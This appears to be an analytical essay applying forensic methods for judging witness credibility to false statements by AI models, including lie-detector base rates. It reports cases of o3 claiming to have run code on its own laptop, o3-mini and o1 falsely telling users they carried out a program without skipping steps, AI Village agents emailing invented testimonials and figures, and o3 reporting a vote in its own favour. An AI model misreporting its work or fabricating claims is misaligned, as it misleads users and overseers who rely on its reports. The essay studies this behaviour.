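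*Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* (Dodier, Barzykowski and Souchay, 2023) gives an example that shows why this history is necessary. A witness to a bank robbery reports a gun that wasn't there. A police officer may have put it into her memory by asking whether the robber had one, or the witness may have added it herself because most people associate guns with bank robberies. Her statement is the same either way, and only a record of the first interview can show whether the officer mentioned a gun. Pérez-Mata and Diges likewise recommend testing hypotheses about how each statement arose.

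German courts have required this kind of reasoning since 1999. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) explain in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that an expert must consider and reject the alternatives before calling an allegation credible. The usual alternatives are a deliberate false accusation and outside suggestion.

The requirement can be unfair to honest witnesses. *Trauma and memory* reports the objection that once a witness has discussed the events at length with a therapist or relatives, nobody can refute the suggestion hypothesis. Köhnken and colleagues accept that an expert can't reject the hypothesis without a verbatim record of such conversations. Language models pose the same problem when their training data are secret, because an investigator usually can't rule out that the model learned the falsehood from those data.

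If a German expert can't reject suggestion as an explanation, the default is not to call the statement credible. But an investigator looking at a disputed statement by a model often already knows that it is false and wants to know why the model made it. There is no natural default explanation in that case, so failing to show that the model lied doesn't show that it confabulated.

### Comparing explanations side by side

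The court's standards don't specify how experts should test the alternatives. Otzipka and Volbert tried a stricter format, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation (+), inconsistent (−) or neutral (0). The analyst then deletes any row with the same mark in every column, because it can't help choose between the explanations. Under Heuer's rule, the most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it in the remaining rows. Supporting evidence counts for less because the same fact can support several explanations.

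In their experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students with some knowledge of credibility assessment read an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each acted as an expert hired by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. About half used the table, and the rest considered alternatives in the usual, less structured way. Those hired by the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those hired by the victim's side. The table did not significantly change this difference or how credible participants found the allegation.

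The case had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the table makes judgements more accurate. Both groups had to consider alternatives, so the result isn't evidence against considering them. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants apparently failed to apply the method properly. The table seems most useful for showing one's reasoning to others, who can then dispute a particular mark. It does little to stop people from favoring the answer they want, and people who study AI deception may well want a particular one.

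### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model OpenAI was preparing to release. Human testers and AI agents generated more than a thousand conversations with the model. It had no tool for running code, yet in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. It defended such claims when users challenged them. The testers were looking for this kind of behaviour, so the count doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

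We can reject the explanation that the claim was true, because a language model doesn't own a laptop. That leaves at least three others. The model may have had no information about how it produced its answer and made up an account, which would be confabulation. It may have represented internally that it had run no code, but said that it had. Or it may have said whatever made the answer convincing, regardless of whether the statement was true. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

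| Evidence | Confabulation | Knowing misstatement | Indifference to truth | Available for o3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge in the same conversation | Defends the claim | Defends the claim | Defends it if that seems convincing | Yes, it defended the claim |
| Neutral question in a new conversation | Makes similar claims, perhaps with other details | Says that it has no laptop | Gives whatever answer the question invites | No controlled comparison seems to exist |
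| Written reasoning | Never considers that no code ran | Notes that no code ran, then decides to claim otherwise | Considers what will convince, but not what happened | Not published |
| Internal readings | Claim not represented as false | Claim represented as false | Readings and claims unrelated across many cases | Not published |

The stubborn defence is the most striking evidence but the least useful. All three explanations predict it, so under Heuer's rule the analyst should drop the first row. The number of transcripts doesn't help either, because giving each of the 71 its own row would count one finding 71 times. Otzipka and Volbert mention a general form of this problem, that the outcome can depend on how the analyst divides up the evidence.

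Transluce suggested that the way OpenAI's reasoning models handle long conversations may be partly responsible. The models write out reasoning before they answer, but their input in later turns doesn't include that reasoning. If a user asks how the model got a number, the input contains the number but no record of where it came from. The model must then admit this or invent a method, much like a person with a memory gap who is pressed for an answer.

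This could explain an invented method, but it doesn't really explain the laptop. A model can know that it isn't a person with a computer without a record of its earlier reasoning. Missing tools might explain the claim to have run Python. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the released model can use Python and other tools while it reasons. A version trained with such tools and tested without them might mistakenly report that it had used Python. That still wouldn't explain the laptop, because those tools don't run on a laptop that belongs to the model.

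The laptop may have come from the many texts in which programmers describe running code on their own machines. Like the gun in the bank robbery, it would then be a detail that fits the usual story. The claim would be an error despite knowledge if the model could have said, when asked plainly, that it has no laptop. Few users would believe the claim, which counts somewhat against a plan to deceive. It counts less against a knowing misstatement, which requires no plan, since training could have rewarded answers that sounded carefully checked.

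The second row would be the easiest to fill in. A tester could ask the model plainly in new conversations whether it has a laptop, then ask it to explain a calculation, with and without giving it a reason to claim that it ran code. Outsiders can't run this test on the pre-release version, so the original 71 transcripts may never be conclusively explained.

### When the reasoning mentions the falsehood

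Some of the missing evidence exists for a related model, o3-mini. Halstead and Westover gave it a short program that searches for the prime factors of 6,340,427. They told it to carry out the program exactly, without skipping any steps, and then report whether it had skipped any. A comment in the code implied that the number was prime, but it equals 1,861 × 3,407.

In their clearest example, the reasoning summary shows the model reaching an answer by quick checks, recognising that it had skipped steps, and deciding to tell the user that it hadn't. This matches the prediction in the third row for a knowing misstatement, and neither confabulation nor indifference explains it well.

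The reply contains two false claims, but the reasoning gives evidence of knowing misstatement for only one. The model also said that the number was prime, which it seems to have believed, since it almost always failed to find any factors. Köhnken and colleagues warn about a similar mixture in testimony. A child who invents an incident at school can describe the real school in convincing detail, so experts should analyse only the part of the statement that the child would have had to invent. An investigator should likewise examine o3-mini's answer separately from its account of how it got that answer.

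Halstead and Westover say they picked the example because it was so blatant. The example is also only a summary of the reasoning. But the model frequently assured users that it had skipped nothing when it had skipped something, so the false claim itself was not rare.

They think training is responsible. OpenAI trained these models with deliberative alignment, in which one stage rewards answers that follow the company's written rules. The program that gives the reward can't see the model's reasoning, so a model that took a shortcut can get a higher reward by claiming to have followed the instructions than by admitting that it hadn't.

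To test this, they compared o1, which had been through that stage, with o1-preview, which they say had not. They gave each model five versions of the prompt and collected about 30 replies to each version. By their published counts, o1 falsely claimed to have run the program properly in 123 of 150 replies and o1-preview in 61 of 151. The text of the post gives much lower rates, 27% and 6.7%. In both sets of figures o1 made the false claim more often, but the two models may have differed in other training too.

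Another of their findings seems less well supported. Removing the comment about a prime number made o3-mini much less likely to lie about its method, which they attribute to lower confidence in its answer. But in the two prompts that differ only in this comment, the other two models made slightly more false claims without it, rising from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1.

Halstead and Westover also consider explanations that involve no learned habit of lying. The program would need up to about 2,500 trial divisions, and a model might take a demand to do them all by hand as an invitation to pretend. Or it might misapply OpenAI's rules, which let a later instruction override the one against lying. If so, they argue, a larger model trained on the same rules should lie less. These explanations concern why the model made the false claim, but they wouldn't make it a confabulation,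 because in the clearest example the model had already noted that it skipped steps.

Their account suggests rewarding the report of what happened separately from the answer, as OpenAI later did in its work on confessions (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025).

### Invented figures in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models in the project tried to promote their work by emailing charities and games journalists. They attempted about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

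Emails about a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits show how useful a complete record is. The charity Heifer International politely declined to use the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite reply meant the charity had reviewed it, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 also received a rejection and understood it correctly, but over dozens of emails its description grew until it had the charity using the tool around the world.

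Sonnet's first claim looks like an honest misreading, because Sonnet's reasoning contains the mistaken inference. Of the listed explanations, suggestion may fit Opus, since another agent supplied the falsehood. Opus's saved notes, which are part of every prompt it receives, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Tekofsky thinks Opus may have held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

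Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, clear evidence in the context is enough to attribute a belief, but these notes gave conflicting evidence. The email about validation is therefore a doubtful case of knowing misstatement. Neither note supports the claim about worldwide use, however, so Opus must have added it.

A tester with access to the notes could delete Sonnet's claim and have Opus write the email again, a test that a forensic psychologist can't run on a witness. If Opus no longer claimed that Heifer had validated the tool, suggestion would explain why it did so the first time. If Opus still made the claim, Sonnet's mistake would be a minor factor at most.

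Suggestion can't explain the emails about a puzzle game, because no agent had passed on a confusing claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers and player numbers. Its reasoning at that point contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". It considered what the numbers were for but apparently not whether they were true, which matches the table's prediction for indifference. Sonnet 4.5 told a games channel that it had followed its videos "for years", a phrase as typical of such emails as the laptop is of a programmer's story.

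Tekofsky reports that 16 models had run for dozens to hundreds of hours without one clear case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. This is evidence against frequent, openly planned lying. It is weaker evidence against knowing misstatement in general, since a model needn't write down that a claim is false before making it. How strong that evidence is depends on how often lying models do write this down, which surely varies with the model and the task.

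It also matters whom the errors favour. When the agents voted on whether o3 should remain their leader, o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking, but 9 of the 13 votes were against it. An agent guessing without any preference should sometimes err against its own interests, so guessing becomes a poor explanation if the errors nearly always favour the agent. Lying and indifference both remain possible. Because o3 hadn't looked at the votes, it may not have known that its figures were wrong.

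Some of o3's false statements seem to have begun as knowing inventions and later become sincere mistakes. It tended to fill gaps with plausible placeholders, such as an invented account name. Tekofsky suspects that when the agent's notes were later compressed, they lost the remark that the name was made up, and o3 then repeated it in good faith. People can similarly come to remember their own inventions as fact, but here an investigator could compare the earlier notes with the later ones and find where the label disappeared.

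### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose an investigator adds a lie detector to this evidence, and it flags the statement. What the flag is worth depends on how common lies were to begin with. Let *b* be the share of statements that are lies, *d* the share of lies that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other statements that it wrongly flags. Then:

P(lie | flagged) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

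Suppose 1% of 10,000 statements are lies, and a detector catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of the other statements. It flags 47 of the 100 lies and 99 of the other 9,900 statements, so only 47 of the 146 flagged statements, or about 32%, are lies. These numbers are invented, but the detector's accuracy is roughly comparable to that in several of the studies above.

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can be wrong about far more than 1% of the statements it flags. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses court cases in which people confuse rates like these, including through the prosecutor's fallacy and neglect of the base rate. A negative result is also weak evidence here. The detector clears 9,854 statements, including 53 lies, so the chance that a cleared statement is a lie falls only from 1% to about 0.5%.

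If a second detector with the same accuracy also flagged the statement, the 32% would rise to about 96%, provided the two detectors make mistakes independently. Two probes that both respond to an instruction to role-play don't make mistakes independently, so the second flag would add little.

In the cases above, the investigator already knew that the statement was false. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 statements, 9,000 are true, 900 are confabulations and 100 are lies. The investigator can exclude the true statements, so a tenth of the remaining 1,000 are lies. The result then depends on how often the detector flags confabulations, which may differ greatly from how often it flags honest, true answers.

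| Confabulations wrongly flagged | Flagged confabulations | Flagged lies | Share of flagged falsehoods that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 47 | 84% |
| 10% | 90 | 47 | 34% |
| 47% | 423 | 47 | 10% |

In the last row, the detector responds to falsehood of any kind, so a flag doesn't help the investigator tell confabulation from knowing misstatement. Most studies of lie detectors measure the false-alarm rate on true answers, which could be 1% in all three rows. Before using a detector on a case like the laptop claim, an investigator would also need to know how often it flags statements that the same model has confabulated.
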